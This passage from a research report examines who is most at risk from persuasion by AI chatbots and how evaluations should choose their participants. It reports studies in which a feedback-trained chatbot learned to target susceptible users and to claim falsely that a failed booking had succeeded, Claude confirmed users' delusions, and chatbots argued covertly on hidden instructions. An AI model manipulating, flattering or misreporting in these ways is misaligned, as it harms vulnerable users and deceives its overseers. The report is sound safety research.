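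The other pairs are much harder to compare. Fluid intelligence seems to protect people far more than the tutorial does. But fluid intelligence was tested with trick problems, which intelligent people could often solve themselves, whereas the tutorial was tested with donations, and reasoning can't determine the right amount to give. The warning seems to help more than need for cognition, which reduced switching by about a sixth as much as a conversation increased persuasion over a bare hint. But the warning worked on opinions that have no right answer, unlike the questions where need for cognition helped.

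These averages also don't show who benefits from a warning. Orchinik and Rand do not report their results by education or reflection. DiGiuseppe and Robison recorded education but do not report whether it changed the effect of their warnings. Such breakdowns would help to show how warnings work. If warnings make people check more, they should help able people most. Suppose a warning raises the share of claims people check from 40% to 80%. Someone whose checks succeed 90% of the time would then catch 72% of false claims instead of 36%, while someone whose checks succeed 10% of the time would catch 8% instead of 4%. If warnings only make people distrust all the LLM's claims, ability should make little difference.

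## Who bears the risk: exposure, susceptibility and stakes

A group can be easy to persuade and still be at little risk, because hardly anybody tries to persuade its members or because their mistakes are cheap. The harm we should expect depends on three things:

expected harm = chance of meeting a persuasive attempt × size of the shift × cost of being wrong

The table compares two invented groups: retired people who seldom use a chatbot, and managers who use one every day and sign contracts for their companies. The size of the shift is how much a persuasion attempt raises the chance of a wrong decision.

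| | Chance of meeting an attempt in a week | Size of the shift | Cost of a wrong decision | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 2% | 20 points | $500 | $2 |
| Managers | 20% | 5 points | $5,000 | $50 |

The managers are four times as resistant, but their expected harm is 25 times as large. The two groups would be equally at risk if each attempt shifted the managers by only 0.2 points. An experiment that gave both groups the same persuasive conversation would measure only the size of the shift, so the retired people would seem to be the ones who need protection.

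Multiplying averages can also mislead when the members of a group differ. Suppose half of a group has a 20% chance of encountering a persuasion attempt and shifts 10 points if it does, while the other half never encounters one and wouldn't shift anyway. The average chance is 10% and the average shift is 5 points, which multiply to 0.5 points. The true average is 1 point, because the attempts reach only the people who are easy to persuade. If they mostly reached people who are hard to persuade, multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

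### Whether the message reaches anybody

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to have the persuasive conversation, so they can't show how often people would have one otherwise. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The chatbot was to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, used the chatbot without these instructions. The researchers assigned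 one of these two groups, with 632 people, to have a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. This conversation was part of the final survey, which 514 of the 632 answered.

The table shows how far each method moved people towards the chatbot's side, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column treats a proposed payment of $1,500 a month as if it were on a ballot.

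| | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | Change in votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, partly because basic income never came up for four in ten people in the covert group. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the group. They then gave everybody on the platform an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which nearly doubled the share. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. In ordinary use, fewer people would probably have encountered the message.

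Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people they reached by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments took up a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Having more of these conversations didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks therefore seem to persuade people much less than the long, fact-filled conversations in other experiments.

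The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The effect was also larger among the platform's heaviest users and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, but most differences between subgroups were too uncertain to rely on. Judging by the p-value, the experiment could reliably have detected a difference in effect between trusting and distrusting people only if it was at least about 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the average effect. The researchers compared 20 background characteristics across the three groups, including education and political interest, but no test of reasoning.

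A company that tried covert persuasion might also lose some users. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the study.

These results apply mainly to politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. A chatbot with a hidden aim to sell loans would therefore have many more opportunities than one with a hidden aim to change votes. Velez and colleagues also suggest that the people who bring up politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be hard to change. If so, an estimate of political risk based on average exposure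 and average susceptibility would be too high.

### Who uses chatbots

Educated people use and trust AI more than others do. The table shows results from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which is based on a survey of 1,090 American adults in November 2025.

| | High school or less | Some college | Bachelor's degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their personal lives | 50% | 60% | 78% |
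| Use AI at work | 38% | 48% | 74% |
| Have some or a lot of trust in information from AI | 41% | 48% | 61% |

If people's opportunities to be persuaded by AI were proportional to their personal use of it, graduates' views would have to shift 36% less each time than those of people with a high school education for the two groups to be equally at risk. If opportunities were proportional to use at work, the figure would be 49%. These figures are rough, because someone who uses AI twice a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

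The graduates' greater trust in AI could add to their risk. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. But the graduates' trust may partly come from using AI for tasks it does well. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. The survey can't show how much of this gap exists because using AI builds trust and how much because people who already trust AI use it more.

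Older people have less contact with chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The gap in daily use is wider in relative terms. Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of people aged 65 and over.

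The difference may not last. NORC found that personal use of AI in general, not only chatbots, rose from 36% to 50% among people aged 60 and over between April and November 2025. An estimate of who is most exposed could be out of date within a year.

People also differ in what they use chatbots for. About one in five adults under 30 told Pew that they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, roughly twice the share among people in their thirties and forties. Asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner gives it a kind of influence that asking for a recipe does not.

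### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

An AI system might also learn to seek out the people it can influence most easily. Companies can train an LLM on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some users may give good ratings to bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an LLM learns from such ratings.

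The researchers used simulated users. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and in most of the experiments another copy of the same model played the user and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

In one experiment, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs or steal. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urges. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encourage their urges, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

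Such a chatbot could look harmless on average. If it raises the chance of a dangerous decision by 30 percentage points among the 2% and doesn't affect anyone else, the average effect is 0.6 points, too small for most experiments to detect.

Williams and colleagues described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the results were similar when they left gullibility out of the descriptions. These users became targets because they rewarded encouragement, and an intelligent person can do that too.

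Another experiment depended even less on the user's character. The chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the error themselves and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Even a very intelligent user could not have checked this within the conversation.

Because these experiments used only simulated people, they show what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in commercial products. But there is some evidence that real users reward harmful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

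### Crises, dependence and delusions

Sharma and colleagues also used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The main classifier's ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time, on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk.

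About one conversation in 300 showed that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute personal crisis. Both the risk of distortion and signs that it had happened were more common when users were more vulnerable, emotionally attached or dependent, and when they treated Claude as an authority over them. Bereavement or isolation can make people vulnerable however numerate they are, so a test of reasoning would not identify them. But the researchers did not measure reasoning ability, so it may still have helped some people in these situations.

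Risk also varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, the most common use. Time spent with a chatbot can therefore be a poor measure of exposure. If the rate for software were 0.5%, a programmer who had 14 conversations a day about code would have fewer risky ones, on average, than somebody who had one conversation a day about their marriage.

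Claude mostly agreed with what users already suspected and seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Users then asked for more confirmation and built on its answers. In one group of long conversations, typically with 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or coincidences at work, and Claude treated them as proof of a conspiracy against them, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". In another group, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings.

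In a group of about 50 cases, users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, and most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. People can stop relying on an advisor once they realise it was wrong, as many did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues when they received feedback. But the users who acted on their beliefs seem to have treated each new confirmation as further evidence that they were right.

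Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work by Østergaard and colleagues that links long chatbot conversations to delusions and real-world harm. Their own study looked at single conversations without medical histories, so it can't show whether such delusions arise in people with no earlier mental illness. It also can't show that Claude caused the delusions, since many users arrived with suspicions that might have grown anyway. Intelligence could help such a person notice that their theory explains away every objection, or help them extend it.

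### Scams and older people

Scammers can use AI to reach people who have never opened a chatbot. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked a link in at least one AI-written scam email. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

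This experiment had no younger participants, and comparing it with others could mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested 101 people with university affiliations and found a click rate of 54% for emails that AI had written and targeted automatically, and 12% for ordinary scam emails. Only 11% of the older volunteers clicked, but they received general offers, such as free coffee at a charity event, whereas AI had tailored its emails to the university participants using information about them. The lower click rate among the older volunteers may therefore be due to the emails and not to the people.

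Financial losses are no better a measure of susceptibility. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, reports FBI figures showing that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024. People in their thirties and forties lost $4.6 billion. The figures include only reported losses, and they cover all internet crime, whether or not it involved AI.

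Older people may lose more to scams because they are contacted more often, are easier to deceive or have more to lose. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024 showing that over 147,000 victims aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion, an average of about $33,000 each. If scammers deceived 1% of older people and 1% of younger people, but took $60,000 from each older victim and $5,000 from each younger one, older people would lose 12 times as much per person without being easier to deceive. This possibility is worth taking seriously because older participants judged headlines better than younger ones in the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled.

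### What a mistake costs, and who pays

Losing the same amount of money harms some people more than others. A wealthy investor may barely notice the loss of $2,000, while somebody on a low income could miss several months' rent. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 41% of people on low incomes used a chatbot, compared with 66% of people on high incomes. In NORC's survey, 35% of people with incomes below $30,000 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 58% of those with at least $100,000. So the people who can least afford to lose money may be less likely to lose it because of a chatbot, though this doesn't protect them from scam emails.

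When someone is persuaded of something false at work, the harm often falls on other people. Suppose a chatbot convinces a benefits officer of a false reading of the rules, and the officer wrongly refuses $100 to each of 500 people. The claimants lose $50,000 in total, while the officer loses nothing. If the chatbot had convinced a single claimant instead, the loss would have been $100. Persuading the officer does 500 times as much harm, so even if the officer were a tenth as likely to be persuaded as the claimant, the expected harm would still be 50 times as large.

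Sophisticated people may be less safe than assumed, because they are more likely to hold jobs in which they decide for others, where the stakes are higher. Graduates are also about twice as likely as people with a high school education to use AI at work. Expertise probably helps, as knowledge did in several experiments on AI advice, but it would have to help a great deal to offset the higher stakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, even people who were confident and right often gave up their answer when an LLM argued against it. A professional with colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect might be more careful.

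Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons appear to use chatbots for help with speeches. An LLM could have more effect by changing one minister's mind about a policy than by changing the minds of thousands of voters.

Small effects on voters can also add up. A shift of 1 percentage point in votes, the central estimate for covert persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, could decide a close election, although their data are also consistent with no effect. Each persuaded voter would bear almost none of the resulting harm, and most of it would fall on everyone else living under the new government, including people who had resisted the message or never encountered it.

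### Vulnerability in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

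Low reasoning ability is not on this list, though it can count when it results from something that is, such as young age or an intellectual disability. A healthy 40-year-old who can't work out a percentage is not covered for that reason alone. Poverty can qualify as an economic situation, and the Act's introduction gives extreme poverty as an example. A scheme that exploited a poor person's urgent need for money could therefore fall under the ban, while exploiting the same person's poor arithmetic might not.

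It is also unclear how far the ban would protect the people whom Williams and colleagues simulated. Being trusting, or depending on a chatbot, is not in itself a disability or a matter of age. A lawyer could argue that an isolated person is in a "specific social situation", but would also have to show that this situation caused the vulnerability.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The system must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must again result or be reasonably likely. A chatbot that tricked a manager into a ruinous contract could meet these conditions. One that quietly argued about basic income probably would not, because a changed opinion about a policy is hard to describe as significant harm.

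The Act's introduction adds that a company need not have intended the harm. This could matter for chatbots trained on user ratings, which might learn to manipulate people without anyone telling them to.

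## How evaluations should choose their participants

To test whether cognitive sophistication protects people from persuasion by AI, researchers need enough participants, wide variation in sophistication among them, and a good measure of it. Experiments on AI persuasion rarely have all three. Most researchers wanted to know how persuasive LLMs are on average, and a few hundred people recruited online can be enough to answer that.

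### Who takes part

Many of the experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Others recruited university students or people on voter lists. Google DeepMind also recruited paid online workers to test whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

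| Experiments | Participants | What people had to do to be included |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 experiments | 76,977 British adults on Prolific | Be fluent in English and pass a writing test |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and canvassers | 6,923 adults on Prolific | Be fluent in English and pass a test of engagement |
| Jones and colleagues, first three experiments | 671 psychology students at one American university | Pass attention checks, not rush, and not look anything up |
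| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | 386 American adults on Prolific | The same, with English as a first language |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 registered voters in three American states | Join a new chatbot platform and stay active for four weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 3,590 online workers in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India | Exchange at least five messages with the chatbot, or read a set of cards |

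All these people chose to take part, and Velez and colleagues show how much that can change a sample. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters. 7,099 started the first survey, 4,423 joined the platform and 3,160 entered the experiment, which is about one in 1,600 of the voters emailed. According to official voter records, 83% of the people in the experiment had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Only 16% were Republicans, compared with 31% of all registered voters. Voter records don't include reasoning ability, so nobody knows how the sample differed from other voters on it.

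Self-selection limits who an experiment's result applies to. It doesn't make the comparison within the experiment unfair, because researchers still choose at random which participants meet the persuader.

### Who is missing

People who dislike long text conversations seldom sign up for a study that consists of one, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such people may respond differently. Weak readers are also likely to be missing, because a writing test screens many of them out and the LLM's messages of nearly 300 words discourage others. On McGuire's account, weak readers could be hard to persuade because they can't follow the argument, or very easy to persuade once an LLM explains it simply. They might also respond differently to a spoken conversation, but these experiments used text.

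None of the experiments in the table recruited children. People in an acute crisis are unlikely to fill in paid surveys, and even a random sample would contain few of them. Sharma and colleagues found a severely vulnerable user in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they examined. If participants were severely vulnerable at the same rate, an experiment with 1,000 people would include about three.

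The rules also exclude or restrain people who check facts. Jones and colleagues excluded 25 people across their four experiments for consulting outside sources, and Akbulut and colleagues did not allow participants to leave the browser window. Without such rules, researchers could not tell what had changed people's minds, and a web search would have exposed the charities that Akbulut and colleagues had invented. But careful thinkers know when and where to look things up. These experiments therefore measure how well people resist persuasion without looking anything up, and may underestimate how well sophisticated people protect themselves elsewhere.

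### How a narrow sample hides a difference

When participants are too similar in some trait, the trait's effect is harder to measure. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose each extra standard deviation of numeracy reduces an LLM's effect by 2 points, but a study includes only people of above-average numeracy. The relationship is the same in this group, but numeracy varies only 60% as much as in the population, so researchers would need about 2.75 times as many participants to measure the relationship equally well.

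Adding participants won't help if the relationship between sophistication and persuasion changes outside the range of the sample. For example, numeracy might make no difference among people who can work out a percentage, while people who can't might be much easier to persuade. A study of university students could then correctly find that numeracy doesn't protect them, but that result wouldn't apply to the people most at risk. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were slightly harder to persuade, but this may not hold for the wider population. Only the students in their sample answered the need-for-cognition questionnaire, and universities select students partly for their ability and interest in study.

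Screening out careless participants can narrow the range of participants too. There is a strong case for removing people who click at random, because they add only noise. But a person who fails an attention check may also skim what a chatbot tells them and agree with it. Researchers can reduce this problem by screening before the conversation and reporting how many people failed. They could also let some of those people continue and analyse their results separately.

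People who leave after the conversation starts are a bigger problem, because the persuader may have caused them to leave. Suppose 10% of weak readers give up on an LLM's long messages without changing their minds, while the rest move 10 points. The true average for weak readers is 9 points, but researchers who count only those who finished would report 10. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out at this stage. Hackenburg and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they assumed that these people's opinions had not changed.

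Dropout was somewhat higher in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, at 3.5% to 5%. In two of the four, more people dropped out when they talked with a human than when they talked with an LLM. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated how much the missing people could have changed the results in the worst case, and the LLMs still had an advantage. To check whether dropout could explain a finding about ability, researchers would have to do the same calculation separately for people with high and low scores.

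### People who have seen the test before

Regular survey participants may recognise the bat-and-ball problem and remember that the ball costs 5 cents. Their scores then partly measure how many surveys they have done. Changing the story, as Meyer and colleagues did with the drill and hammer, corrects for people who remember only the answer, but not for people who remember the trick. Researchers can ask participants whether they have seen a problem before, use less familiar problems and add a different kind of test, such as Raven's matrices.

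Repeated participation could also affect persuasion. The first three experiments with debaters and canvassers included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. People who learn in one study that an LLM was trying to persuade them may be more guarded in the next, as people were after Orchinik and Rand's warning. Hackenburg and colleagues found that LLMs were also more persuasive than humans in people's first sessions, but this doesn't show whether experience changes how a trait affects persuasion.

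Some participants may have a chatbot answer for them, which can make reasoning ability seem protective when it isn't. Suppose an LLM shifts every real participant's opinion by 10 points, whatever their ability, but 10% of participants let a chatbot complete the whole study. The chatbot gets top marks on the reasoning test and gives the same opinion before and after the conversation. These participants make up 20% of the upper half of scores, so the measured effect there is 8 points, compared with 10 in the lower half. Researchers would wrongly report that ability reduces persuasion by 2 points.

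Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. This slows cheating, but participants can still retype an answer or photograph the screen. Testing some participants in person would show whether the online scores are believable.

### How many people it takes

Finding out whether an LLM persuades people takes far fewer participants than finding out which people it persuades more. Suppose half of *N* participants talk with the LLM and half are in a control group. Let σ be the standard deviation of their final opinions, after adjusting for their initial opinions. The standard error of the average effect, which is how far off the estimate typically is by chance, is 2σ ÷ √*N*.

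For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (This is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance, which researchers call power.) We can rearrange this to get the number of participants:

*N* = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ effect)²

If σ is 20 points and the effect is 10 points, *N* is (2.8 × 40 ÷ 10)², or about 125.

Now suppose researchers want to know whether the effect differs between the more numerate and less numerate halves of the sample. Each half contains only *N* ÷ 2 people, and the chance errors in both halves affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is 4σ ÷ √*N*, so

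*N* = (2.8 × 4σ ÷ difference)²

An evaluation needs about 12,500 people, or (2.8 × 80 ÷ 2)², to detect a 2-point difference between the two halves of its sample, such as an effect of 11 points in one half and 9 in the other. That is 100 times as many as it needs to detect the average effect of 10 points. The difference is a fifth the size of the average effect, which multiplies the number by 25, and comparing two effects multiplies it by another four.

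Researchers can reduce this number by using people's actual scores. Splitting the sample in half treats somebody just above the middle as if they were the best in the sample. If numeracy follows a bell curve, the average person in the upper half scores about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the average person in the lower half. A difference of 2 points between the halves therefore means that the effect changes by about 1.25 points per standard deviation. The standard error of this slope is 2σ ÷ √*N*, so

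*N* = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ 1.25)²

This gives about 8,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, half-hour sessions would cost about £750 to measure the average effect and £48,000 to measure the difference, before any fees.

The next table uses the same assumptions to show the smallest difference that experiments of various sizes could reliably detect. The last column shows the effect in each half if the average effect were 10 points.

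| Participants | Smallest difference between halves | Effects in the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16.0 points | 18.0 and 2.0 |
| 420 | 8.7 points | 14.4 and 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 12.8 and 7.2 |
| 3,160 | 3.2 points | 11.6 and 8.4 |
| 8,000 | 2.0 points | 11.0 and 9.0 |

An experiment with 1,000 people could probably detect a difference in persuasion between the more and less numerate halves if the less numerate half changed their views nearly twice as much. But if the effects were 12 and 8 points, it would miss the difference about half the time.

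These figures assume a perfect measure of the trait. With the short numeracy test mentioned earlier, which had a reliability of 0.59, the required sample rises from 8,000 to about 13,600. Researchers who report no moderator have therefore often run a test that could not have found one. Readers can judge such a result from the estimate of the interaction and its margin of error. An estimate of zero with a margin of ±1 point is good evidence that the trait makes little difference, but with a margin of ±8 points it is almost no evidence either way.

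A small control group is another weakness. The first two experiments with debaters included 6,489 conversations with unrestricted LLMs but only 1,547 in the control group. If the standard deviation were 20 points and every conversation came from a different person, the smallest detectable difference between people in the upper and lower halves of a trait would be about 2.5 points. Splitting the same conversations equally would reduce this to 2.0 points. But many people had several conversations, and repeat conversations add little information about a trait's effect because the person's trait score is the same each time.

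### Design choices and what they cost

Measuring traits before the conversation prevents the persuader from changing the scores. Jones and colleagues gave their questionnaire on need for cognition afterwards, so the conversation may have changed people's answers. Akbulut and colleagues also measured AI literacy and trust in AI only afterwards. A test measures ability better than a self-rating does, but trick problems may put people on their guard just before they meet the persuader. Giving the test a week earlier would avoid this, though some people won't come back for the conversation.

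Researchers can also choose more people with very high or very low scores. If they took 40% of their sample from the top quarter of numeracy, 40% from the bottom quarter and 20% from the middle half, they would need about 5,300 people to have conversations, compared with 8,000 in a random sample. They would first have to test about 8,500 people to find enough at the extremes, but a short test costs less than a 14-minute conversation. Leaving out the middle would save more, but then they couldn't tell whether people in the middle are the easiest to persuade, as McGuire's theory sometimes predicts.

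A sample like this doesn't resemble the population, so the researchers have to weight the average effect, counting each person from the middle 2.5 times and each person from the extremes 0.625 times. The weighted average is only as precise as one from a random sample 64% as large, but with 5,300 people, that is still far larger than necessary.

Testing many traits makes false alarms likely. If 14 unrelated traits made no difference, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about half the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests solves this, but raises the required sample from 8,000 people to about 14,400, or to about 10,700 with three traits. Researchers would therefore do best to choose a few traits in advance, such as numeracy, cognitive reflection and knowledge of the issue, and register the choice publicly. They can still test others if they present those results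 as suggestions for later research.

Researchers need to include both true and false positions to tell discernment from general stubbornness, but this requires more data. Detecting a gap of 2 points between a trait's effect on movement towards false claims and its effect on movement towards true ones would take about four times as much data, or 32,000 conversations. About 8,000 people could provide them if each discussed four claims, some true and some false. It would be sensible to withhold the right answers until the end, because participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from feedback which advisors to ignore.

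Researchers should also look for the few severely affected people whom an average can hide, like the 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The average shift is 10 points if everybody moves 10, but also if 5% of participants move 60 and the rest move 7.4. Researchers can't observe how far the persuader moved any one person, because they don't know what that person would have thought otherwise, but they can compare the spread of opinions in the treatment and control groups. If the control group has a standard deviation of 20 points, the treatment group's will also be 20 in the first case, but about 23 in the second. Equal spreads don't prove that everybody moved equally, since people who start closer to the persuader's side may move less, which narrows the spread. Reporting how many people in each group changed by more than, say, 40 points would also help.

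Researchers need to recruit some groups in person. They could meet weak readers through adult education classes and older people through community centers, and read the questions aloud. This is slow, so the groups will be small. With 200 people, half of them in a control group, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about ±5.5 points. A study of that size could detect that an LLM moves weak readers 25 points and online workers 10, but it could not distinguish 12 points from 10.

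### People whom researchers should not expose to harm

The people at greatest risk are often the ones it would be wrong to manipulate in a study. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, even with their general sample. They invented the investment funds and food supplements that the chatbot recommended, and let participants risk only a small bonus. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz on what had been false. The researchers left vulnerable groups and topics such as companionship and mental health for future work.

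Even participants in an ordinary sample need some protection. Velez and colleagues built a platform that people used in their daily lives for three months. Some were likely to bring up personal problems, so the researchers set up automatic alerts that let them respond to sensitive or unsafe conversations.

Excluding vulnerable people from experiments spares them the risks of the research, but they still encounter AI products whose effect on them nobody has tested. As a compromise, researchers could test them with persuasion that can't hurt them much. A teenager could discuss with a chatbot which of two invented games is better value, with a parent's consent and a researcher ready to stop the conversation. People who have recently lost a relative could talk with a chatbot that encourages them to keep regular mealtimes.

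Harmless tests may not reveal who is vulnerable to more dangerous persuasion. A grieving person who ignores advice about mealtimes might still believe a chatbot that claims to speak for the dead. To study dangers like this, researchers can use past conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. These records show what people did with a real product, but not what they would have done without it.

### Simulated participants

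Researchers can avoid these ethical problems by having an LLM play the participant. They can cheaply simulate thousands of people, including children and people in crisis, without hurting anyone. They can also randomize a single trait, which is impossible with real people, for example by giving two simulated people the same life story and making only one of them good with numbers.

But the result shows how the LLM portrays an innumerate person, which may not be how innumerate people behave. If its training texts mostly describe clever people as hard to fool, its clever characters may be hard to fool too. Using those characters to test whether intelligence protects people from persuasion would then be circular.

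Some evidence suggests that simulated conversations differ from real ones. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in discussions of public policy. With real people, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such tactic when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal. Both rates were higher with simulated participants, and the researchers think this is because those participants behaved differently.

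Replaying real messages seems to work better, though not perfectly. Velez and colleagues fed their covert chatbot the opening messages of real conversations while developing it. In these replays, the chatbot brought up universal basic income in 30% of conversations when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it. The gap was wider in the first week of real use, when it raised the topic with 29% of participants when arguing for it and 16% when arguing against it.

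Simulated participants are useful for finding dangerous behavior in an LLM before anyone encounters it, and for choosing which instructions or topics to test on people. They are a poor substitute for people for learning who is persuaded. Researchers could make simulations more trustworthy by first simulating experiments whose human results they already know, and checking that the same kinds of people change their minds.

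### What developers and public bodies do

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the new category as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. The company then reported manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, which describes that model's abilities and risks. It released the fuller studies in March 2026, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presented them as findings on how people could misuse AI to change others' thoughts and behavior.

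These studies show how much the choice of participants can matter. Results differed between countries on every measure in all three subjects. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to take a further step, but fewer of them became more confident in the view they already held. Some of this may be because participants in each country discussed different policies and received different bonuses. Even so, a company that tested a model only on British and American workers would have had little basis for predicting its effect in India.

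The studies are less useful for the question of cognitive sophistication. In their main results, Akbulut and colleagues compare subjects, countries and instructions, but not people of different reasoning ability. The nine experiments averaged about 1,100 people each, divided among three conditions. If one of them had measured opinions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of two conditions could reliably have detected only differences of about 6.5 points or more between the upper and lower halves of a trait. The control group read cards that favored one side, so the results measure how much more persuasive the chatbot was than one-sided written material, and understate its effect compared with no persuasion at all.

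Other developers have published less that would help. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that mention manipulation or related ideas, but say standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage. Any such document would be more useful if it stated who took part, whom the researchers excluded and the smallest difference between groups they could have detected.

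The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has helped to run the largest experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans for the debater and canvasser experiments in advance, but did not use a power calculation to set the number of participants. They recruited as many people as time, money and the recruitment platform Prolific allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. This was ample for comparing LLMs with humans. They have published the data behind their results, so outsiders can reanalyse participants' opinions and traits. But the institute does not let them share most transcripts, because these often contain personal details and could help somebody train a more persuasive model, so outsiders can't study most of the conversations to see why some people resisted.

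The EU's AI Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that accompanies it define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful results, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. This creates a different problem for evaluators, because the Act's ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and no ethical experiment can cause such harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured small changes in belief and behavior as a warning sign. They also counted manipulative tactics, which a company can do before it releases a model.

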